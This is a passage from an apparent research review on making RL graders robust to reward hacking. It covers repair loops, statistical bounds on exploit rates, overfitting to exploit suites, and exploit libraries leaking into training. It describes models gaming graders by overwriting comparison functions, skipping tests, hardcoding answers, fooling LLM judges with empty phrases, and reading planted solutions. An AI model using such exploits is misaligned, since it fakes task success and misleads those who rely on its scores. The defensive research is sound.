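With the gates in place, the fixed bank preserved nearly all honest work but gave fairly little protection. Without them, it protected much better, but honest attempts passed 11.4 percentage points less often than after separation alone. Some of the apparent security presumably came from rejecting all attempts more often, as with the over-strict KernelBench graders. After five rounds, repeated search protected against attackers who had the code about as well as the ungated repair did, and it accepted 91.8% of honest attempts instead of 83.0%.

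Repeated search also slightly lowered the pass rate of honest attempts. After 15 rounds, that rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with separation alone and 2.6 points lower than with the gated fixed bank.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the full loop used more computing. Its model fees were about $153, compared with $25 for the fixed bank, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what one can conclude about repeated search. More attacks can't fully explain the better results, though, because two rounds allow at most six attack attempts per task, far fewer than the fixed bank's limit of 45, and still outperformed the gated fixed bank against all three kinds of attack. The extra repairs and checks may still have helped.

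Repeated search should also do better for a more basic reason. A repair adds new code, which can have weaknesses that no attack collected before the repair can target.

One example is a task to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. After separation, the grader still received the agent's whole working folder, so a submission could replace the tests. The fixer limited the outputs to the one file that needed changing and gave the grader its own tests. The hacker then tampered with a shared library's comparison function, which the tests used to decide whether two results matched. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that one too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. In further exploits, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The fixer added an independent check of the answers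 and required every test to finish.

The single repair from the fixed bank also gave the grader its own tests, but it kept the vulnerable library function. With access to the code, Opus 5 then beat that version in all three attempts and the version from the full loop in none. The researchers chose this task as an illustration, so such a clear-cut result is not typical. The attack on the fixer's own comparison function matters most here because that function did not exist when the fixed bank was collected.

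### Do attackers who can read the code overstate the threat?

A policy in training usually can't read the grader's code, so verifier-aware attacks arguably test for a danger that rarely arises in training. On this view, the KernelBench result is a success, because none of Opus 5's unhinted attempts to cheat worked.

Other evidence supports this. The only two exploits Rajan found on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version of the benchmark, both required the attacker to have read the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, Rajan's attacker exploited far fewer tasks when the reference fix was hidden from it, as it would be from a policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate that models use BenchJack's exploits in ordinary runs, and that some of these exploits may be hard for a model to devise.

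This is a good reason not to treat 88.7% as a forecast of how often a policy would cheat, but a weaker reason to consider the graders safe. Outside KernelBench, unhinted attacks by Opus 5 still beat 17.6% of the repaired Terminal Bench tasks and 50.3% of the SETA tasks. The attackers were told to cheat, which a policy normally isn't, but they had only three attempts and could not learn from a reward after each one.

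The zero on KernelBench is less reassuring at the scale of training because it comes from only about 159 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be nearly 2%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce almost 200 exploits, and training would reinforce each one that earned more than the honest submissions in its group. A policy's actual rate could be far lower, but 159 attempts are too few to tell.

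The grader's code is not always secret either. Public benchmarks often publish it, so a model may have seen it in training or may find it online. The 25 runs in which Opus 5 downloaded a task's repository show that agents do look for outside material when they have network access. If the grader is in the same container as the agent, the agent may be able to read its code directly.

A team that worries only about attackers without access to the code still has a reason to test with attackers who have it, because the resulting repairs can also stop attackers who don't. In the Terminal Bench experiment, Opus 5 attacked without hints or access to the code, and after separation alone it succeeded in 30.1% of attempts. In one version, the loop's hacker could not read the grader, and the loop's repairs lowered that rate only slightly, to 25.8%. When the hacker could read the grader, the repairs lowered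 it to 12.1%.

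## What does a perfect score prove?

The upper limit of nearly 2% for Opus 5's unhinted attacks on KernelBench comes from a short calculation that applies to any unbroken run of failures, including the failed exploits in a suite that a grader passes completely. The calculation is sound, but engineers usually have a broader question in mind.

### Zero successes in n attacks

Suppose that every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

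upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A perfect score sets an upper bound on the true rate of successful attacks. If the rate were above that bound, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely. The usual formula for a margin of error is useless here because, with no successes, it gives a range from zero to zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand therefore proposed a "rule of three" in 1983, according to *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020). The rule approximates the upper bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attacks, and is close enough when n is more than about 30.

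| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 133 | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 straight failed attacks before a team can claim an attack success rate below 1%. Such a run doesn't prove that the rate is zero, because if one attack in 200 succeeds, all 299 will still fail about 22% of the time.

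The repair loops described earlier marked a grader as robust after a hacker failed three times, which is very weak evidence. A hacker that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row in one round out of eight. Over ten rounds, this has a 74% chance of happening at least once, assuming that repairs don't change the hacker's success rate. The attempts in those loops were also not independent, because the hackers read summaries of their earlier failures.

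### 133 attacks or 15 strategies?

The final KernelBench grader rejected all 133 stored attacks that Zhong and colleagues replayed, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.2% on the attack success rate. But that calculation treats the attacks as independent, and they came from only 15 strategies, each tried about nine times. A fix that stops programs from tampering with the clock, for example, will probably block every attack that uses that strategy. Counting each strategy once raises the upper bound to 18.1%.

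All 133 attempts are relevant to whether another attempt at one of the same strategies would work, but they amount to only 15 trials of whether a new strategy would. An engineer who is about to train a policy against the grader mostly cares about new strategies, so 18.1% is the more appropriate figure.

Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped trials like these:

effective number of attacks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

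Here m is the number of attempts per strategy, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same strategy. All 133 attacks count as independent at ρ = 0, but only 15 do at ρ = 1. If ρ were 0.5, the attacks would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the bound would be 10.5%. Zhong and colleagues don't report this correlation, but success varied widely by strategy in their Terminal Bench results. After the repairs, the least successful of the eight known strategies worked in 15% of attempts and the most successful in 73%.

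Even 18.1% may be too low, because the 15 strategies are the ones people had noticed and published by the time of the study, not a random sample of possible strategies. The 18.1% bound applies to a sixteenth strategy only if that strategy comes from the same sort of source, and neither bound covers kinds of exploit that this source never produces.

All 49 attacks made without the code, for example, missed the exploit that slowed the reference program. This correctly suggests that an attacker without the code rarely finds it (the upper bound is 5.9%), but it is not evidence that the weakness is absent. Hackers with the code used the exploit successfully twice. In another variant, the loop's hacker could not read the code but the fixers shared their repairs. The resulting grader accepted none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 unhinted attacks but 6% of its hinted ones.

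### Estimating what nobody has found

The record of past discoveries gives some evidence about what is missing. If an attacker keeps finding exploits of familiar classes, new classes are probably rare for that attacker. The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise:

chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ exploits found

Suppose a hypothetical team has found 200 exploits and sorted them into 40 classes, 12 of which contain a single exploit. The estimated chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, which is about one in 17.

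To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 200 exploits at random. The chance that its class is missing from the other 199 is exactly 12 in 200, because 12 of the exploits are the only members of their classes. The next exploit found should have about the same chance of belonging to a class missing from the 200 already collected.

Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimate is the square of the number of species seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If eight of the team's classes contain two exploits each, the estimate is 12² ÷ (2 × 8), or nine undiscovered classes. Together those nine would account for only about 6% of the exploits this attacker finds, so each must be fairly rare.

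The same reasoning works for whole runs of an attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5's three runs in Rajan's audit produced 85 successes on 35 tasks. At most ten of those tasks can have been exploited in only one run, because 11 such tasks would limit the total to 83 successes (11 from those tasks and 72 from the other 24). Dividing ten by the three runs suggests that a fourth run would add at most about three new tasks. Three runs are a small sample, but this gives a team a rough idea of what another search would find.

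### From codebreaking to software testing

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953 (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the program as a species.

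In his main example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was less than 1 in a million. Judging by the time since the last discovery, a new path would have seemed more likely at 24 hours than at 12, because that time had fallen from 18 minutes to 31 seconds.

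The fuzzer had found no crashes. Böhme argues that a crashing input would therefore count as a new species, so the estimated chance that the next input is a new species is also an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. This is useful for graders because it works even when every attack has failed. A team can label each attack by its approach and by whether it succeeded. Any success would then carry a new label, so the number of labels seen once, divided by the number of attacks, bounds the chance that the next attack will succeed.

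Böhme compares this with Laplace's rule of succession, which ignores the kinds of input and estimates the chance of a first failure as 1/(n + 2). For the KernelBench suite, the rule gives 0.7% if n is the number of attacks and 5.9% if n is the number of strategies.

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't apply to the 133 stored attacks. The researchers chose the strategies and had a model try each one about nine times. This design left no strategy that appears exactly once, so the formula gives zero. The estimate needs attacks from an attacker that chooses its own strategies, so it should be used on fresh attacks rather than on the suite.

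### What the estimate assumes

The estimate depends on how exploits are divided into classes. The same exploits would give the invented team an estimate of 100% if it treated each one as its own class, and zero if it used BenchJack's eight broad classes and had seen each class at least twice. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to text written by language models, notes that sorting by wording puts paraphrases in separate classes, which overstates novelty. A sensible rule for graders is to put two exploits in the same class if the same repair should stop both.

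Exploits that combine several weaknesses cause a different error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth test of a program enters a long stretch of code that no earlier test had reached. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of about 10. The paper instead counts the tests that contain at least one such block, which gives 3 in 100. In real programs, the uncorrected estimate would lead testers to waste about seven times as long before stopping. A team whose exploits often chain weaknesses together should likewise count the exploits that contain a new weakness instead of counting the new weaknesses.

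The estimate also applies only to what the attacker can produce. Böhme compares this to a net, which won't catch species smaller than its mesh. An attacker without the grader's code may stop finding new classes long before an attacker with the code would.

The most serious problem for graders is that the attacker changes, while the method assumes that each class keeps the same chance of turning up throughout the search. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they save inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them. Böhme expected the resulting error to shrink as a search went on, but in his own example the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours, then rose sharply and eventually passed 5,000.

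Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk for fuzzers that adapt. A tester who relied on them might need to run the search for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The researchers developed corrected estimates for fuzzers, but a policy in training adapts differently.

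Suppose a policy initially produces an exploit once in 10,000 submissions. A sample of 200 submissions will almost certainly miss it. If the grader accepts the exploit, training makes it more common, and it may eventually dominate. Nobody could have predicted that from the first 200 submissions. Replacing the attacking model can have a similar effect all at once, as the move from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 did in Rajan's audit.

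For training, the total chance of finding something new arguably matters less than the chance of finding the most common undiscovered class, because a policy needs only one exploit that it can repeat. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) provides bounds for the latter. These bounds still apply only to the attacker that supplied the sample, so they need recalculating when the attacker changes.

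### Can repairs ever cover everything?

These estimates would be unnecessary if engineers could repair the grader until no exploits remained. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that any fixed set of guardrails, the rules that block unacceptable requests to an AI system, will miss some of those requests. The theorem doesn't settle whether engineers could remove every exploit, because they can keep adding to a grader's defences.

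Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study defences that grow. Their result for a finite set of attacks needs three conditions:

- Discovery: in every round, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of being found.
- Repair: the defenders successfully block every attack that they find.
- Retention: an attack that the defence blocks stays blocked.

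If there are N attacks, then after t rounds:

chance that any attack still works ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t

This shrinks towards zero, so the defenders will eventually finish, but it may take many rounds. With 100 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, they need about 760 rounds to be 95% sure of having blocked them all.

Defenders can block every attack much sooner if each repair covers a whole class. Suppose the 100 attacks fall into ten classes of ten, and the defenders find one of the 100 at random in each round. Blocking all 100 takes 519 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack they found, but 29 if it blocks that attack's whole class.

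If the set of attacks is infinite, however, a grader can always remain exploitable even though every exploit is eventually fixed. Suppose the defence blocks attack 1 in round 1, attack 2 in round 2, and so on. Every attack is eventually blocked, but after any given round infinitely many still work, and an attacker needs only one of them.

The number of possible submissions to a grader is finite, because submissions have a maximum length and agents have limited time. For a few graders, engineers can test every possible submission, such as when each one is a choice of four letters. But a program of 1,000 tokens (the units of text that language models write), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000 possible forms. Vassilev makes the same point about prompts, which are finite in number but far too numerous to test.

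A list of forbidden programs wouldn't help much either. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that every program has infinitely many equivalents, because one can always add parts that never run. No algorithm can recognise all the equivalents of a given program. Limits on size and running time make their version of the safety problem solvable in principle, but still intractable in general. These are worst-case results and don't show that any particular grader has a weakness. They suggest that graders of programs and computer use are, for practical purposes, closer to the infinite case.

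Counting classes instead of individual submissions makes the finite result look more relevant, but graders often don't meet its conditions. The discovery condition fails if the hacker has no realistic chance of thinking of an exploit. The repair condition fails if a patch blocks only one form of the exploit. The retention condition fails if a repair introduces a new weakness, as the fixer's comparison function did in the Astropy task. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the defence stopped covering attacks on that function once the fixer wrote it.

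Replaying a suite directly tests retention, but only for the attacks in the suite. A perfect score shows that those attacks, in their stored form, do not currently work. It provides no evidence about discovery, so it doesn't show whether other exploits remain to be found.

### What to report beside a perfect score

Majumdar and Chavan say that one successful retest is not enough when a grader's verdicts vary from run to run, and that a claim of protection must then include an acceptable failure rate and the evidence for it. They also recommend storing harmless cases, which are equivalent to honest controls. A team should also report how many graders it tried, since choosing the one that scored best makes the bounds too optimistic.

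It is also worth stating how many of the stored attacks ever worked. An attack that failed against the original grader is no evidence that a repair succeeded. On KernelBench about 82 of the 133 attacks had beaten the original, and using that number raises the upper bound from 2.2% to 3.6%, before any allowance for repeated strategies. For fresh attacks, the report should give the number of attempts, the exploits found, and the number of classes seen only once. A full statement of the KernelBench result could include the following:

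| Item | KernelBench result from Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Attacks accepted | 0 of 133 (upper bound 2.2%) |
| Strategies that worked | 0 of 15 (upper bound 18.1%) |
| Attacks that beat the original grader | About 82 of 133 |
| Definition of success | A reported speedup of at least 12-fold |
| Honest solutions accepted | 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, after the researchers had over-strict checks relaxed; none before |
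| Attacker | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hints but without the grader's code or any feedback |
| Fixers' knowledge of the suite | The researchers did not give them the strategies, but all 15 were already public |
| Fresh search | A weaker model with access to the code was still finding new exploits when the run ended |

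## When does passing the suite become a target in itself?

The bounds in the previous section assume that the stored attacks are an independent test of the grader. The attacks stop being independent if somebody trains the grader on them, picks the grader that scores best on them, or keeps revising a grader until its score goes up. Publishing the attacks causes a separate problem, because a policy may learn from them. All of this can happen without anyone meaning to cheat, but each problem leaves signs a team can look for.

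### Training a judge on known tricks

Engineers can easily train a language-model judge on a library of exploits by labeling each exploit as a wrong answer and adding it to the judge's training examples. The best evidence on how well this works comes from judges that compare an answer with a reference answer and reply yes or no.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to a few stock words that introduce a solution without containing one, and the judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then tried ten similar empty answers, some only punctuation, on ten existing judges. Meta's LLaMA3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6%.

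As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues expanded the set of 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 answers that contained only the first sentence of a solution, labelled them all as wrong, and trained a new judge called Master-RM. They kept the ten test phrases out of the new examples so that the phrases would remain a fair test. The smaller version of Master-RM accepted the phrases 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Multi-sub RM, and agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did.

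*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested judges on the same ten phrases and on a much larger pool of short strings, often hundreds per question set. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge, as a range across four question sets.

| Judge | Ten known phrases | Wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 0% to 0.3% | 49.5% to 99.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0% to 0.6% | 2.3% to 10.8% |
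| Master-RM | 0% to 0.02% | 2.3% to 9.6% |
| General-Verifier | 0% to 0.02% | 0% to 3.8% |

These judges look almost equally good when tested with the ten phrases, but with the wider pool Omni-Judge failed on 96% to 99.8% of questions in three of the four sets. The extra chances that a bigger pool gives an attacker can't explain the difference. On one set of mathematics problems, the ten phrases together fooled Omni-Judge on 0.01% of questions, so a thousand equally weak phrases would fool it on about 1% at most.

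Master-RM resisted new strings far better than Omni-Judge, but so did Multi-sub RM, which was not trained on the 20,000 added examples. Those examples nearly eliminated failures on the known phrases but lowered the failure rate on the wider pool by about one percentage point at most. Master-RM's resistance to new strings therefore seems to come mainly from the original 160,000 examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted the known phrases 14.3% of the time overall and General-Verifier 9.7%, but Li, Wu and Liu found that the phrases almost never worked against either. A different prompt format may explain the disagreement. If so, the phrases stopped working for a reason that had little to do with the judges' general strength, much as the stored Safari test did.

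The wider pool's results are a worst case because each string replaced the entire answer. When the researchers added the strings to the end of an incorrect solution, the average success rate was 58.1% against Omni-Judge and zero against both Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. But a policy can still end up replacing its whole answer, as happened in the collapsed run.

General-Verifier has the best results in the table, yet all five training runs that used it as the grader collapsed. When a solution ended before reaching an answer, the grader generated one itself and accepted it. Neither the ten phrases nor the wider pool tests for this fault.

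### When the training entries are also the test

Li, Wu and Liu also trained Omni-Judge on 265 of their strings, all found using judges from one family of models. They then tested it on the same pool and on 572 strings from other families. They sorted the strings into nine classes by the mechanism that seemed to fool the judge, and compared several ways of choosing training examples.

| Strings used in training | Success rate of the 265 strings | Success rate of the 572 other strings |
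|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| All 265, without balancing the classes | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each class | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Ten, spread across the classes | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Ten that fooled the judge most often | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Fifty, spread as far as the pool allowed | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| The ten phrases from Zhao and colleagues | 0.5% | 15.0% |

If the 265 strings were the regression suite, every trained judge would pass almost perfectly, but their failure rates on other strings ranged from 4.0% to 99.9%. After unbalanced training on the whole pool, the judge scored perfectly on the suite but was slightly worse against the other strings than it was before training.

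Two of the nine classes supplied 230 of the 265 strings in the pool, so training without balancing the classes showed the judge few examples of the other seven. The set of fifty was also skewed, because the rare classes ran out of strings and two classes supplied most of the additions. The researchers trained the judge only once on each of the smaller sets, so chance may explain some of the odd differences, such as ten strings working better than 265.

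For Omni-Judge, a later search produced 3,954 new strings, and the result was similar. Of these, 12.3% succeeded after balanced training and 31% after unbalanced training. Balancing the classes made almost no difference for two other judges, which accepted less than 1% of unfamiliar strings after either kind of training. Balancing therefore seems to be more a precaution against a lopsided library than a general improvement.

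Training on known exploits can still be well worthwhile. In one experiment, a small policy learned to solve mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. With the original judge, five of ten runs collapsed into exploiting it. With a judge trained on the exploit strings, none of ten did, and the average number of wrongly rewarded answers fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000. But the training strings are no longer a valid measure of how good the new judge is, for the same reason that the tests given to an automatic repair tool aren't a valid measure of how good its patch is.

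The clearest sign of this problem is a gap between the grader's scores on entries used to train or repair it and its scores on other entries. To measure the gap, a team has to record which entries it used and should compare the scores class by class. An easier check is to reword some entries. Zhao and colleagues found that a phrase close in meaning to one of their ten phrases still fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of questions in one set. If a judge rejects a stored phrase but accepts its paraphrases, it has probably learned the wording.

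Some repairs don't use the suite's entries. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. For one large judge, the success rate of the ten phrases fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell less, from 62.3% to 50.1%, on open-ended reasoning questions, where the judge often needs to see the question. Because nobody fitted this change to the phrases, they remain a fair test of it.

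### Choosing the best of 20 graders

A suite's score can also become too optimistic when nobody trains on any of the entries. Suppose a team builds 20 graders, each of which blocks 90% of exploits, and keeps the one that does best on a suite of 50. Each grader misses five exploits on average, but some will be luckier than others. If X is the number that one grader misses, and the graders' mistakes are independent, then:

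expected misses of the best grader = P(X > 0)^20 + P(X > 1)^20 + P(X > 2)^20 + …

Each term is the chance that all 20 graders miss more than a given number of exploits. For zero, one and two exploits, the terms are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. All the terms add up to 1.5, which is the number of exploits the best-scoring grader is expected to miss. Its expected score is therefore 97%, although it will block only 90% of new exploits. There is a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score.

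A larger suite reduces the problem. With 500 entries, the expected score of the best grader is a little over 92%. But this assumes that the entries are independent, which near-copies are not. Suppose the 50 exploits form ten classes of five, and a grader always blocks either all of a class or none of it. Each grader then has a 35% chance of a perfect score, so about seven of the 20 would tie at 100%.

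Real graders differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better than one chosen at random. They also share code and make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. In the extreme case, 20 copies of one grader would all get the same score. But a team may have tried more graders than it realises, because every draft of a judge's prompt counts as a candidate, and so does every version at which the team might have stopped a repair loop.

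To check for this, the team can score the winner on entries that weren't used to choose it and see whether the score drops. In the example, it should fall from 97% to about 90%. A single comparison on 50 new entries isn't conclusive, because chance alone moves such a score up or down by about four percentage points.

### How scores leak information about a hidden test

The 20 graders in that example existed before anyone saw a score. In practice, engineers often look at one grader's score before building the next, which makes the problem worse. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied this as test-set reuse.

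Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin with a standard bound for k candidates that somebody chose in advance and scored on n independent test cases:

P(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 500 entries and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about six percentage points for one candidate grader and eight for 20, so the number of candidates matters little. But these margins don't apply once candidates depend on earlier scores.

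Blum and Hardt demonstrate the failure with an attack on a competition in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels and learn how many they got right. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that got more than half the labels right, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept guess has a slight advantage by luck, and the vote combines these advantages. With 100 labels and 100 random guesses, the combined guess would get about 71 labels right but would do no better than chance on new ones. In general, the gap between the score and the true accuracy grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of guesses and n is the number of labels.

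A suite that mixes exploits with honest controls also has hidden labels, which mark the submissions a grader should accept. A repair program with no access to the entries could therefore still fit the suite if it received an exact score after every attempt.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers can use their training data freely, but they can check a result against the held-out data only through a program that limits what its answers reveal. If the answers carry little information, only a few sequences of answers are possible, so only a few graders could have resulted. The standard bound then applies again, with the number of possible graders in place of k.

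Suppose a team tests ten graders in succession on 500 entries. If it learns only whether each one passed, its choices could have led it to any of 1,023 graders, and the worst-case margin of error rises from six percentage points to ten. If it learns each exact score, the worst-case margin rises to 24 points. Reporting only pass or fail therefore gives some protection, but that protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size.

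Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Developers can submit as often as they like, and the error grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. The Ladder showed only a small bias under the voting attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a machine-learning contest run by Kaggle, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method.

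One version of the Ladder calculates its own margin. Under its formula, a grader that corrects one more entry and changes nothing else never receives a new score, however large the suite is. This is sensible for measuring graders, since one entry is weak evidence, but it would make the suite useless for finding regressions, because engineers need to know exactly which old exploit has started working again. Engineers can do both by running an open suite that reports every failure and measuring the grader on a separate sealed set.

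Reporting a separate score for each exploit class also reveals more than reporting only an overall score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. The attacker saw either only new records in the overall score or the scores on every task for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Its final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials with the detailed scores, compared with 49% with the overall records. The researchers leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Class scores are still worth having, but a team that gives them to its repair program should not also use them as an independent measurement.

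*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a loop much like those that repair graders. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a simple classifier, and the loop scored them all on the same test set. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. The paper's method, which returns only the decision to accept or reject and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, reduced that share to zero. Its final classifier was almost as good as the best from any other method.

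The drawback is that this method requires a lot of evidence. Suppose a team uses it with one new grader per round and a 5% chance of error over the whole search. The first new grader would have to correct about eight of the old grader's mistakes without making any new ones. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, a new grader would have to correct about 21. A suite of 50 exploits can't provide that much evidence once graders miss only a handful of them.

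### Why reuse often does less harm than the theory allows

Experience with competitions is more encouraging. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle contests that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores. One possible reason, noted in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. Another, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder.

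This reassurance probably applies only partly to reward exploits. The contest that Blum and Hardt examined had 12,000 test cases, and its final ranking used cases of the same kind. A suite may have a few dozen exploits, many of them near-copies, and the next exploit may belong to a class that the suite lacks. The ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose private test has only 100 tasks, is a closer comparison. By 2024 it had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

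A program that repairs graders can also write a rule for one particular case, which an ordinary classifier rarely does. The BenchJack patches that rejected certain file names or file sizes were rules of this kind. Repairs that refer to incidental details of a stored exploit have probably been fitted to the suite. Another warning sign is a score that rises by one entry at a time over many rounds while the results on unused entries don't change. The number of times the suite has returned a score since anyone last added new entries also limits how much the score can be trusted.

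### When the policy learns from the library

A public library of exploits lets other teams test their graders, but it may also end up in a policy's training data or prompt. The policy may then try exploits it would rarely have produced by itself, while the grader's score on the suite stays the same.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave four small open-weight models information about three known exploits, then trained them with a grader that was vulnerable to all three. In one experiment the prompt described the exploits. In another the models first read synthetic documents containing facts about the testing software, and the prompt did not mention exploits. All four models learned to exploit the grader in both experiments. Some versions of the prompt included an instruction not to use the exploits, which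 delayed and reduced exploitation but did not prevent it.

The exploits then spread through shared code. The researchers gave other models ten reference programs that a trained model had written for different tasks. With programs from one trained model, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Programs from models that had only read the documents or only gone through the training had almost no such effect. A library can therefore leak through a policy's past work even if the policy being trained never reads the library.

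Hu and colleagues also had a stricter grader, used only for checking, that stopped all three exploits and so would have scored perfectly on a suite built from them. A few submissions from two of the models still passed it, and most of these had the expected answers written into the program, an exploit that was not among the three.

A more serious worry is that a policy learns from the library to look for exploits in general. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks in which exploits do different amounts of harm. A model trained to use exploits that did minor harm also used seriously harmful ones much more often. EleutherAI used its Djinn library to train models to exploit coding problems. This behavior spread to other problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

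Training on descriptions of reward exploits may be enough to induce reward hacking, even without examples. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward exploits but did not demonstrate them. One set, of about 150 million tokens, portrayed its Claude model as driven to maximise reward. A suite of a few hundred entries is far smaller and would make up a tiny fraction of a modern training set. The experiments show that the effect is possible, but they provide little evidence of how strong it would be for an ordinary public library of exploits.

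### Prompts that name known exploits

A team might also use its library to write warnings into a policy's prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested this in August 2026 by adding increasingly detailed warnings to its tasks, which kept the planted solution and tests in one folder. The table gives the share of tasks in which each of two models opened the planted files.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
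|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| A general warning to avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| An order not to read the named folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Four of the five models in the study opened the files less often as the warnings became more specific. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened them more often after the general warning, but this may be partly chance because each model attempted each task only once per condition. GLM-5.2 considered whether an order not to read the files still allowed it to run them.

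A warning that names known exploits can lower the measured rate of cheating while leaving the grader just as weak. If the exploits return when the tasks are run again without the warning, the improvement came from the prompt. Training against a fixed detector can likewise move a policy to exploits that the detector misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model penalised for one kind of exploit learned to use another in about 26% of its attempts.

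Signs that the library has leaked are easiest to find in submissions the grader rejects, so these are worth keeping. A policy may copy an odd variable name or an unnecessary step from a stored exploit when nothing in the task calls for it. A team can also compare how often the policy tries published and unpublished exploits of the same class. If it tries the published ones much more often, it has probably learned from them. Leakage can also distort fresh attacks, because an attacking model that has read the library may keep producing the classes it found there, which makes new classes look rarer than they are.

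### When a pass is still informative

A pass is most useful when the grader was changed without using the suite as a guide. If engineers update the software that times GPU programs and all the known clock exploits still fail, that is good evidence that the update did not reopen those weaknesses, even if the exploits are old and public. If a repair program had instead worked through the same exploits until none succeeded, the pass would show only that the repair program had finished.

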